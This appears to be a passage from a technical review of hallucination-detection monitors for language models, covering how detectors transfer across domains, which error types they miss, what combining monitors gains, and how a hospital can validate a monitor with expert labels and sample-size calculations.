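Some tasks are hard for every detector, whatever data it was trained on. The trainable detectors in *OpenHalDet* learned from every dataset, so the differences between tasks in its results are not transfer gaps. The table shows which of the 16 detectors did best on each kind of task for two of the models.

| Task | Best on Llama-3.1-8B | Best on Qwen3-14B |
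|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM, 0.82 | MIND, 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | PRISM, 0.80 | MIND, 0.84 |
| Summaries | PRISM, 0.68 | PRISM, 0.67 |
| Mathematics | MIND, 0.84 | Length-normalised entropy, 0.83 |
| Science problems | PRISM, 0.81 | MIND, 0.81 |
| Code | EigenScore, 0.72 | Semantic entropy probe, 0.69 |
| Tool use by agents | SAPLMA, 0.93 | SAPLMA, 0.88 |
| Multilingual questions | SelfCheckGPT, 0.74 | MIND, 0.75 |

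PRISM, MIND, SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe use hidden states from a single answer, while the other detectors compare several answers to the same question. No detector performs best everywhere, and the best one usually changes with the model. An operator who chose PRISM for its results on Llama and then switched to Qwen3-14B would get scores of only 0.56 on code and 0.57 on multilingual questions.

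Training is not the only reason a detector's performance varies between domains. Length-normalised entropy, which measures how improbable a model's sampled answers are under the model's own probabilities, uses no labels and so has no training domain. On Qwen3-14B it still scored 0.83 on mathematics and 0.51 on summaries. A detector moved from mathematics to summaries would therefore score much lower even if it transferred perfectly.

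The benchmark may also make weak detectors look better than they are. It reports more than 500 scores by task, and none is below 0.50, although many are barely above it. A detector that guesses should score below 0.50 about half the time, so the researchers may have reversed the direction of some scores to suit the dataset. An operator without labels in a new field couldn't do this, and the direction did sometimes flip in the matrix of hallucination neurons. *OpenHalDet* also has no medical or legal dataset, so it can't show how well a detector could do on a hospital's own material, even without transfer.

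### Possible explanations for the mixed results

Model size is a poor explanation for why transfer worked in some studies and failed in others. The gap for hallucination neurons was smallest in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, but the next smallest gaps were in the models with 4 and 3 billion parameters. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe did almost as well on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B as with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. Transfer therefore mostly failed in one study that used Llama-3.1-8B and worked in another. The trivia probe failed on school word problems in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Much larger models might behave differently, but none of these studies tested one.

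It seems more important for transfer that "error" means the same thing in both domains. The arithmetic probes were used to detect the same kind of mistake in sums and word problems, and Obeso and colleagues used one labelling procedure for their long training answers and for the medical test. In the matrix of hallucination neurons, by contrast, an error could be a forgotten fact, a misread legal holding or a wrong sentiment label.

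A single label can cover several kinds of failure. Simhi and colleagues separated errors that a model made despite having the relevant knowledge from those it made because it lacked that knowledge. Adjusting the model's activations removed up to 22% of the first kind and less than 8% of the second. If most trivia errors come from missing knowledge and most errors in clinical notes occur despite the model having the knowledge, a probe that detects missing knowledge perfectly could still do badly on the notes.

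How researchers label data and train a probe also affects which signal it picks up. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on hidden states from the same layers of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. They compared two kinds of wrong solution to mathematics problems: "near misses", which the model could still have rescued, and solutions that one step had made unrecoverable. The probe trained on whether the final answer was correct gave the unrecoverable solution a higher chance of being right than the near miss in 76% of comparisons. The other, trained partly on how often fresh continuations reached the right answer, did so in 40%. The probes also differed in other ways, including their training schedules, so the labels may not be the only cause. Since the two probes tended to rank failures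 in opposite orders even within mathematics, there is no reason to expect every probe labelled "error detector" to behave alike in law.

A shared definition isn't enough, however. When Campos and colleagues changed the dataset and programming language but kept the same definition of correct code, their probe on gpt-oss lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when choosing between programs for the same problem.

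Labelling individual tokens or details, as Obeso and colleagues did, could help a probe transfer because one answer then contains both right and wrong examples. A probe can't separate a false date from a true one in the same paragraph by recognising the topic or format. That may be enough when each answer has only one label, as in the hallucination neurons study and the one by Dubanowska and colleagues. Nobody has isolated the effect of finer labels, and Obeso and colleagues also used broader training data and read the whole hidden state. Their probes trained only on short trivia did badly on long text, so finer labels don't guarantee transfer.

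That failure is better evidence for breadth, because training on long, varied answers fixed it and more trivia did not. But adding subjects can also create a shortcut if some subjects contain far more errors than others, as happened with RAGTruth. Such differences are common. In the tests by Suresh and colleagues, Llama-7B answered 43% of the trivia questions wrongly and 77% of the Google queries. A probe trained on both sets together could lower its loss just by learning to recognise Google queries. A broad training set therefore needs plenty of right and wrong answers in each subject.

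Shortcuts based on task format have the most direct support, because Dubanowska and colleagues measured how well one of them could perform. Such shortcuts could also explain the good transfer between law and science. Surface features are informative within a single subject too. In the mathematics study, a classifier using only eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the probe on hidden states. If a probe relies on similar features, it may fail when the hospital moves from step-by-step calculations to discharge letters, even if the model's underlying uncertainty looks the same in both.

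Researchers could separate the effects of subject and format fairly easily. They could build a transfer matrix across the subjects of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Xiao and colleagues used, with the same number of right and wrong answers in each. That would show how much of the gap remains when only the subject changes. A second matrix could keep the medical questions the same and vary the format, from multiple choice to short answers to full clinical notes.

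## Which errors each kind of monitor misses

Even a monitor that transferred perfectly to a new field would miss errors that don't affect the evidence it uses. Comparing an assistant's answers to the same question won't reveal a wrong dose that the assistant gives every time, and checking them against last month's drug table won't reveal a mistake about a drug that came onto the market last week.

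### Errors the model repeats with confidence

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse monitors do on errors a model repeats every time. Each model answered a question once with random sampling off and 15 times with it on. A wrong answer counted as repeated if all 16 answers had the same meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia.

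| Monitor | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the researchers selected errors on which the model gave consistent answers. The drop in the other signals' performance is more informative because the researchers didn't use those signals to select the errors.

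In a comparison of nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. If newer models follow the same trend, a monitor's recall could fall when a hospital upgrades its assistant.

A second model helps because it usually makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. For the last row of the table, Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer, trained another probe on that model's hidden states and took a weighted average of the two scores.

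A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In an example from Simhi and colleagues, Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when asked directly, but answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt also told it to be factual and precise. Across three models, similar prompt changes caused errors on 4% to 14% of the questions that a model otherwise got right every time. With everyday prompts, the models were highly certain of 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Declining to answer when uncertain worked well on errors in general but much less well on these high-certainty errors, while probes performed only slightly worse on them.

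*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that are corrected when the question is put in equivalent words from those that recur in every wording. A monitor that rephrased the question several times could catch the first kind, but a wrong answer that recurred every time would look reliable.

In finance, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that 38% to 53% of confident errors were computation errors, in which the model had the right figures but reached the wrong result. Signals from the model's output scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on these errors, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for a probe. A domain monitor that redid the calculation should catch most arithmetic errors if it used the right formula.

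### False relations between real things

A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training text. The error comes from a strong association rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well monitors detect such errors.

The researchers counted an error as "associated" if blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt changed the model's predictions by more than the average for correct answers. About 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors met this test. Five detectors, three of them probes, had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest.

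The selection rule makes the task harder because it picks errors that resemble correct answers in one internal respect. But token probability, which the rule didn't use, also fell to chance level.

Associated errors made up about 29% of the errors on the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and about 1% on the least popular. Hospital staff probably ask about common drugs more often than about rare ones, so this weakness may matter more in practice than it would at the overall rate of 16%.

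A domain monitor that checks only whether a drug and a disease exist would pass a false claim that the drug treats the disease. Checking the claim against a table of approved uses would catch the error. A general verifier that uses search has to read what a page says about how the two are related, since a page may mention both without supporting the claim. Verma's tests showed how often models fail at this kind of check when a cited court case is real but does not support the point.

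### Omissions

Self-error signals do little to catch omissions, which can outnumber hallucinations in clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general verifier that reads both the transcript and the note does better, using 495 pairs of clean and flawed notes. The researchers made each flawed note by removing, adding or altering one fact in the clean one.

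Across eight designs, language-model judges scored the flawed note below the matching note without the error in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%). Rewording the prompt, voting and automatic prompt optimisation did not produce usable detection.

Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did help. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete ones. If 20% of notes had omissions, about 60% of the notes it flagged would be among them, but it would still miss nearly two-thirds of the faulty notes. A more expensive pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete ones. Neither method could detect that a fact was missing from its proper place if the note stated it elsewhere, although such an omission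 is arguably less serious.

Monitors outside medicine also have trouble noticing missing information. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three Qwen models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to a vocabulary task. They caught 71% to 86% of wrong entries but only 10% to 38% of missing ones. The largest model found the most missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each correct list. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* attributes 73 of 163 wrong predictions by a detector trained for software bug reports to missing or implicit information that was hard to notice.

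A domain monitor can learn what belongs in a document from past examples. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) trained one on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include, then flags those that the new summary doesn't cover. It predicted clinicians' choices better than a prompted language model did and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

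Clinicians also leave things out, and a monitor trained on their summaries could learn to ignore whatever they usually omit. Fox and colleagues compared the human-written notes in two public collections with the transcripts and found an average of 11 material discrepancies per note in one collection and seven in the other. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts.

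### Outdated knowledge and wrong sources

A model may confidently give an outdated answer that was right when its training ended. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) used 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year to test whether monitors can detect this error. In one example, Llama-2-7B named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain, but the coach was Luis Enrique.

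Token entropy, semantic entropy and probes trained to detect wrong answers scored 0.49 to 0.57 at identifying facts that had changed since training. Probes trained to identify changed facts scored 0.83 to 0.95 on six models. These scores measure how well each method detected changed facts, not wrong answers, so the entropy measures and wrong-answer probes may still have flagged some outdated answers.

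A probe's ability to do this is surprising, because a model can't contain information about events after its training. The probe may detect features that make a change likely, such as how long someone had held a post. If so, it might miss an amended statute or a withdrawn drug.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that based health guidance on older, less protective thresholds without warning that they might be outdated. Asking for the rule in force on a particular date may not solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models' accuracy on questions about older guidelines was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. A drug database or a verifier with search can expose an outdated answer, but only if it finds the current rule. A verifier without search may have learned the same old rule as the assistant.

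The assistant may also accurately repeat a bad source. If the hospital's document store still contains a withdrawn dosing guideline and the assistant repeats it, a check against that document, like the one AWS sells, would pass the answer because the two match. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns a worse case, in which an outdated document overrides an answer that the model would have got right.

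Poor sources sometimes make a model less certain. When *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that a system had retrieved, accuracy and certainty both fell sharply on two of three tasks. A clear but wrong document would probably leave the model more certain than irrelevant ones would, so a generic monitor is unlikely to detect the resulting error. Catching it requires a second source that is independent and current.

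### Requests outside a monitor's field

Domain monitors have gaps even within their own field. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, built a monitor called CHECK that compares answers with a database of clinical trials. If the database neither supports nor contradicts an answer, CHECK labels the answer a coverage gap. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B 15 questions about each of 100 trials. When the model saw only a trial's title, 29% of its answers fell into a coverage gap. The share fell to 16% when the model saw the raw trial record and to 2% when it saw a curated summary.

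The 2% was measured under favorable conditions. The summaries came from the same database that CHECK used to judge the answers, and every question was about a trial in that database. Questions about a new drug or another part of medicine would presumably produce more gaps.

A monitor that can only pass or flag can't report that an item is missing from its reference data. It will flag every new drug or recent statute if it treats "not found" as an error, and pass invented ones if it doesn't.

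A monitor can also miss errors that fall outside the list of error types used to build it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewing answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed invented citation details on their own. One noticed them only because the answer got the expert's own name wrong. After the researchers gave the experts a list of error types, specific kinds of hallucination were among the errors they identified most often. A monitor trained on the five error types in MEDEC might also catch other types, but its MEDEC score isn't evidence that it will.

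Domain-specific monitors can also miss errors in conversations that mix fields. A nurse might ask about a dose, then ask whether the hospital must tell a child's parents about an earlier overdose. A medical monitor could pass the reply because the drug facts are right, even if the reply misstates the law. Splitting the reply into claims and sending each to the monitor for its field would help catch that error. But the reply could also misapply a correct legal rule to the medical facts, and neither monitor would check for that.

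### Requests sent to the wrong monitor

An operator with several domain monitors needs a router to choose between them. *Route Before Response* (2026), a study of customer-service software, distinguishes three routing errors: sending a request to the wrong place, sending it on when the system should have stopped, and blocking it without good reason. A hospital's router could similarly select the wrong monitor, select one when none is suitable, or select none even though a suitable one exists.

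The available measurements come from routers that choose a model or a tool rather than an error monitor. The router in *Switchcraft* (2026) misrouted 13.6% of 9,746 requests. None of its models could correctly handle 1,393 of the requests, but it still sent 600 of those (43%) to a model. The equivalent mistake with error monitors would be to give a reassuring score to a request outside every monitor's domain.

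Routers may also depend on obvious keywords. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) reports 98.3% routing accuracy on 60 hand-written requests and 93% to 97% on existing test sets whose requests contained cues such as "redact" or "grep". Only 1 of 100 function-call requests without such cues reached the right specialist. A nurse's follow-up question, "Is that too much?", also lacks such a cue, so a router might send it to the wrong specialist.

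Average accuracy can hide a failure in one field. In *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026), changing the prompt format cut Gemini's routing accuracy for software requests from 89% to 41% but left its accuracy for ordinary chat at 89%. Routing faults also affect final answers. *ODAR* (2026) examined 100 wrong answers from a system that routes requests between models and traced 34 of them to routing and other system faults.

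Suppose a monitor catches 80% of errors in its own field and 20% elsewhere. If the router misdirects 13.6% of requests, overall recall falls only from 80% to about 72%. But monitors catch just 20% of the errors in the misdirected requests, which may well be the unusual ones where monitoring is most needed.

### Error classes and monitor types

In this table, "measured" means at least one study has tested the point directly, and "inferred" means the point follows from how the monitor works.

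| Error | Generic self-error signal | Domain-specific monitor | General verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated with confidence | Repeated answers fail; probes catch some (measured) | Catches it if its records cover the fact (inferred) | A second model helps (measured) |
| False relation between real things | Weak (measured) | Must check the relation, not just the names (inferred) | Often accepts a wrong page in law (measured) |
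| Omission | No missing words to score (inferred) | Can learn what clinicians include (measured) | Near chance unless it lists the facts first (measured) |
| Outdated knowledge | Near chance at spotting changed facts without special training (measured) | Needs current records (inferred) | Needs search (inferred) |
| Faithful use of a wrong source | Probably misses it (inferred) | Needs an independent record (inferred) | Needs an independent source (inferred) |
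| Outside the domain monitor's records | Still gives a score, which may be poor (measured) | Has no basis for a verdict (measured) | Can search more widely (inferred) |

### The arithmetic of two monitors

Since the monitors miss different errors, one remedy is to run two and flag an output if either one flags it. Suppose one catches 70 of 100 errors and the other catches 60. If their misses are independent, the second catches 60% of the 30 errors the first missed, or 18, so together they catch 88. The total stays at 70 if the second catches only errors the first also catches, and rises to 100 if the second catches all 30 that the first missed.

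Using two monitors can also raise the false-alarm rate. If each has a rate of 10% and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. It could be as low as 10% if their false alarms always coincide, or as high as 20% if they never do. The last two columns below show the share of alarms that would be correct if 20% of a domain's claims were wrong, and if 2% were.

| Rule, assuming independence | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms right, 20% wrong | Alarms right, 2% wrong |
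|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitor alone | 70% | 10% | 64% | 12.5% |
| Flag if either objects | 88% | 19% | 54% | 9% |
| Flag only if both object | 42% | 1% | 91% | 46% |

The 18-point rise in recall, from 70% to 88%, overstates the benefit of a second monitor, because an operator could catch more errors just by lowering the better monitor's threshold. If the better monitor's scores for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, accepting a 19% false alarm rate would raise its recall to about 82%, so the second monitor would add only about six points.

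Real monitors often overlap more than this. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined two uncertainty signals with recalls of 88.5% and 90.6%. Flagging an output when either signal was triggered raised recall to 92.4%, but it would have reached about 99% if the signals had missed errors independently. Language-model judges can overlap so much that combining them doesn't help. None of the three groups of judges tested in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) outperformed the best single model.

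### How much combinations have gained

A trained combination can give more weight to the more reliable signals. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers on token probabilities, agreement between answers and the model's own judgments. The combination beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, but often only slightly. On code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its AUROC was 0.89, against 0.87 for the best single signal. It also did better in 23 of 28 tests on a different dataset of the same kind, such as another set of mathematics problems. These comparisons slightly understate the gain, because the researchers chose the best single signal using the test answers.

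Combining a generic signal with outside evidence should help more than combining two methods of the same type, since the two fail for different reasons. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, tested this with evidence from Wikipedia. When one method misjudged an answer, another of the same type was right about 50% of the time, and one of the other type was right 63%.

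Combining monitors in practice produced uneven gains. The table lists AUROCs for length-normalised entropy, for a language model that checks each answer against retrieved passages, and for the two combined.

| Model and questions | Entropy | Evidence check | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Google queries | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Google queries | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trivia | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
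| Llama-3.1-8B, comparison questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

This hybrid beat both of its parts in only six of 12 settings and did worse than the better part in five, although Su and colleagues write that hybrids consistently outperform individual methods. Combining a good monitor with a weak one can give worse results than using the good one alone. Evidence checks were especially unreliable when the search found nothing useful. One flagged a correct answer about who played Cindy Lou Who in a *Grinch* film because it had retrieved no passage about the actress.

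CHECK combines a generic classifier with a domain database and sends an answer to a person when the two disagree. If the classifier accepts an answer that the database contradicts, the language model may have learned a falsehood. If the classifier flags an answer that the database supports, the reasoning may be faulty. When the database doesn't cover an answer, the classifier gives a provisional verdict for a person to confirm.

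Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had people check the classifier's verdicts on coverage gaps for 20 answers, and the classifier was right on 19. The sample was the ten answers with the highest error scores and the ten with the lowest, which should be the easiest to judge, so the result is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy on the answers in between.

Reviewing every disagreement could also take a lot of work. With the two independent monitors in the arithmetic above, a hospital where 2% of claims are wrong would have to review about 186 disagreements per 1,000 claims to find nine errors.

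## Testing a monitor in a new domain with expert labels

To estimate how many wrong doses a monitor will catch, a hospital needs its own experts to read a sample of the assistant's real answers and compare their verdicts with the monitor's alarms. A vendor's tests on trivia or contracts don't measure this. A law firm can do the same by having lawyers review the assistant's memos.

### Defining errors and their severity

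The experts should write down what counts as an error before anyone sees the monitor's results, or the definition may drift towards whatever the monitor catches. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, studied language models that turn a business problem into a mathematical model and code to solve it. Specialists in the field listed 83 types of error, such as turning "exactly two" into "at most two". For some models, up to 31% of the outputs with the right final number still misstated the problem, so the easier method of checking only that number would have missed these errors. Similarly, a hospital's AI assistant can recommend the right dose for the wrong reason. A hospital probably needs a much shorter list, but it should include omissions if the monitor is supposed to catch them.

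Each error also needs a severity grade. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) grades errors in AI descriptions of chest X-rays on three levels: no clinical impact, unnecessary follow-up, and wrong treatment or a missed finding. With grades like these, a hospital can report recall separately for the errors that could hurt someone.

The experts must also decide whether they are judging whole answers, single claims or exact words. Exact words are a poor choice because two pharmacists can agree that a claim about a dose is wrong without agreeing where the error starts. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) reanalysed a dataset of 154 answers in which about 11 people per answer had marked the false words. They scored each person's marks against the majority of the others. Counting only exact matches gave an average F1 of 0.29, while counting shared characters gave 0.65.

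### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample should be a random draw from the model's answers to real requests. Answers that users complained about are easier to collect, but they mostly contain errors that users notice.

The experts shouldn't see the monitor's scores. A pharmacist who sees that an answer was flagged will check it more carefully than the others and find more of its errors, which makes the monitor's recall look better than it is. The experts do need the patient's record and a drug reference, because otherwise they can judge only whether an answer sounds plausible.

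At least two experts should label part of the sample independently. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two pharmacists read 1,000 answers and each marks 20 as wrong, but only ten of those are the same. They agree on 98% of the answers, yet on only a third of the 30 that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

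Two people who each mark 2% of answers at random would agree on 96.08% of them, so kappa here is (0.98 − 0.9608) / 0.0392, or about 0.49. Three people who judged 200 short factual answers for *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa can also be hard to interpret. Wang and Li compared a language model's verdicts with human ones on 210 X-ray descriptions. The two agreed on 83%, but kappa was only 0.15. Wang and Li attribute the low kappa to the base rate, since most of the descriptions contained errors. But the model also judged correct only four of the 38 descriptions that people considered correct, which is a real weakness. Reporting all four counts is safer: descriptions both judged wrong, descriptions both judged right, and the two kinds of disagreement.

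If the experts disagree about many of the errors, they should discuss the cases, tighten the definitions and label a fresh sample.

Even a few bad labels can distort the result. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked language models whether chip-design code met its specifications, and used simulation to label the code. In six of 120 pairs of programs, the supposedly faulty version did the same thing as the correct one. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to miss. A hospital should therefore have another expert recheck the monitor's apparent misses. It should also recheck some of the apparent catches, because rechecking the misses alone can only raise the monitor's score.

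### Fixing the threshold before the test

The hospital should divide the labelled answers into two samples, keeping all answers about the same patient together. It should use the first sample to choose a threshold and the second to measure recall and false alarms at that threshold. If it tried many thresholds on one sample and reported the best result, part of that result would be due to luck.

Gao gives the minimum number of correct outputs needed to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* correct answers. If α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, the true rate will exceed α with probability of at most (1 − α)^*m*. To keep that probability at or below δ, the hospital needs

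*m* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a limit of 5% requires at least 59 correct answers, and a limit of 10% requires at least 29. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent correct cases for calibration, too few even for the 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

These are minimums. The highest of 59 scores is usually a stricter threshold than a 5% limit requires, so the monitor will miss errors it could have caught. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. The guarantee also requires the answers to be independent and to come from the same source as future ones, so a threshold set on cardiology answers is not guaranteed to meet the limit in paediatrics.

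### How many errors the test needs

Correct answers are plentiful, so the number of errors usually limits what a test can show. Suppose the hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 90%. If recall were exactly 90%, the monitor would catch all of *n* independent errors with probability 0.9^*n*. That probability first falls below 5% at *n* = 29, where it is 4.7%. The hospital needs 29 real errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. If 2% of answers are wrong, the hospital would have to review about 1,450 answers on average to find 29 errors.

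Each miss raises the requirement.

| Misses in the test | Errors needed | Answers to review at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1,450 |
| 1 | 46 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 61 | 3,050 |

The hospital has to choose a row in advance, because adding answers after each miss until the test passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level. It also shouldn't choose the first row just because that test is the shortest. A good monitor with a true recall of 95% would catch all 29 errors, and so pass, only 23% of the time.

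One person would need about 60 hours to make 1,450 judgements at the pace of the clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact. Whole answers probably take longer to judge than single statements. If one error in five is severe, showing recall above 90% for severe errors alone takes about 7,250 answers, even if the monitor misses none of those errors.

### Reviewing what the monitor passed

Suppose the monitor has already checked 10,000 answers. It flagged 1,120, and the experts found errors in 140 of those. They haven't yet read the 8,880 unflagged answers. They know that 140 of 1,120 alarms (12.5%) were right, but they don't know the recall:

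recall = 140 / (140 + errors among the unflagged answers)

The monitor's recall is 100% if the unflagged answers contain no errors and 12% if they contain 1,000. The flagged answers are the same in both cases, so a hospital whose staff review only those answers cannot measure recall.

Now suppose the experts read 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find two errors. Scaled to all the unflagged answers, that suggests about 59 missed errors and a recall of 70%. But the exact 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.08% to 2.4%, which means between about 7 and 212 missed errors and a recall between about 40% and 95%. If the experts read 3,000 unflagged answers and found 20 errors, the range for recall would narrow to about 60% to 80%.

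Labelling mistakes matter more among the unflagged answers than among the flagged ones. If an expert wrongly marks 1% of correct answers as errors, the 300 unflagged answers will include about three false errors as well as the two real ones, and the estimated recall will fall from 70% to 49%. A second expert should check every error found among the unflagged answers and reread some of the answers marked correct.

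### Controls the monitor must beat

The hospital should also score some very simple rules on the same test sample, in case the monitor relies on a shortcut.

One such rule, like the one that did well on RAGTruth, uses only the type of task. Wang and Li's X-ray study provides another example. Six models answered three types of question about each image, and on average they made errors in 95% of the answers that proposed diagnoses, 87% of the open descriptions and 33% of the answers to yes-or-no questions. A rule that scored every answer by question type alone would have an AUROC of about 0.84, calculated from these rates.

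Answer length is another control. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model on one dataset hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. *The Illusion of Progress* compared length with established detectors on three sets of short factual questions. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
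|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Answer length beat two of the three detectors on Mistral. Poor labels can make the problem worse. Perplexity scored 0.85 for Mistral on real Google queries when the researchers labelled answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, a method that tends to mark long answers as wrong. The score was 0.58 when they used a language model's verdicts as labels.

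Length and task type are often connected. In Wang and Li's study, answer length had an AUROC of 0.78 overall and 0.79 on diagnoses, but only 0.65 on open descriptions and 0.45 on yes-or-no questions. A hospital should therefore also score the monitor within each task and among answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for length. Its detector scored between 0.96 and 0.98 in each length quartile and 0.87 on the longest tenth of answers, though that group had only 31 answers.

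The last control is a simple linear probe trained on the same labelled data as the monitor. If an elaborate monitor can't outperform it in the new field, the extra complexity isn't justified. An organisation that can't read the model's activations could use perplexity or a simple classifier on the text instead. The controls need to be tuned as carefully as the monitor, including choosing their thresholds on the first sample, because a badly tuned control can make the monitor look better than it is.

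### The developer's rehearsal

A developer can use leave-one-domain-out testing to estimate how well a monitor will work in a new field before any customer tries it. Suppose the developer has labelled answers in trivia, law, finance, science, medicine and code. It trains the monitor on five of these fields and tests it on the sixth, then repeats this until each field has been the test field once. This resembles a real launch more closely than training on one field at a time and testing on each of the others, because a developer would normally train on everything available.

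The test domain must not influence the choice of layer, settings or threshold, and training must exclude related material. For example, HealthBench was a new dataset for Obeso and colleagues' probes, but the probes had already been trained on other medical material.

The developer should publish the score for every field. Five scores of 0.85 and one of 0.55 still average 0.80, but a customer's field could turn out like the sixth, or worse. If the customer's field were effectively a random draw from the same pool as the six test fields, the monitor would have about a one in seven chance of scoring lower there than in any of the six. Good scores in the test fields are a reason for a hospital to run its own test, but they can't replace it.

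### Recalibrating on local answers

If the monitor ranks answers well but its probabilities are wrong, a small local sample may be enough to fix it, as when Xiao and colleagues recalibrated their verifier on 5% of a trivia dataset. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new probability = σ(*a* × *s* + *b*)

Here *s* is the log-odds of the monitor's original probability, and σ turns the result back into a probability. Changing *b* moves all the probabilities up or down, which corrects for a different base rate. Changing *a* spreads them out or pulls them together, which corrects a monitor that is too confident or too cautious. At a 2% base rate, a local sample of 300 answers contains about six errors, so a hospital with that little data should probably fit only *b*.

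Recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as *a* is positive. A monitor that ranks answers at chance can still become perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a 2% probability of being wrong, but it is then useless for choosing which answers to check.

Moving the threshold doesn't help such a monitor either. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.86 must flag about 40% of correct answers to catch 90% of the errors, while one with an AUROC of 0.58 must flag about 84%. According to Gao, more calibration data can support a reliable threshold, but it can't make the scores of right and wrong outputs easier to separate.

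### Planted errors and matched pairs

Real errors are scarce, but experts can create some. For example, a pharmacist could change the dose in a correct answer and have a colleague confirm that the new version is wrong. The original and altered answers then form a matched pair, like the clinical notes that Zhang and Beheshti used.

Testing on pairs quickly reveals which monitors flag almost everything. In Mahmud's test of chip-design code, GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 2% of the faulty programs but rejected 59% of the correct ones, so it judged both versions correctly in only 40% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged both correctly in 95%. Mahmud also checked whether the models had found the real fault. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty programs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

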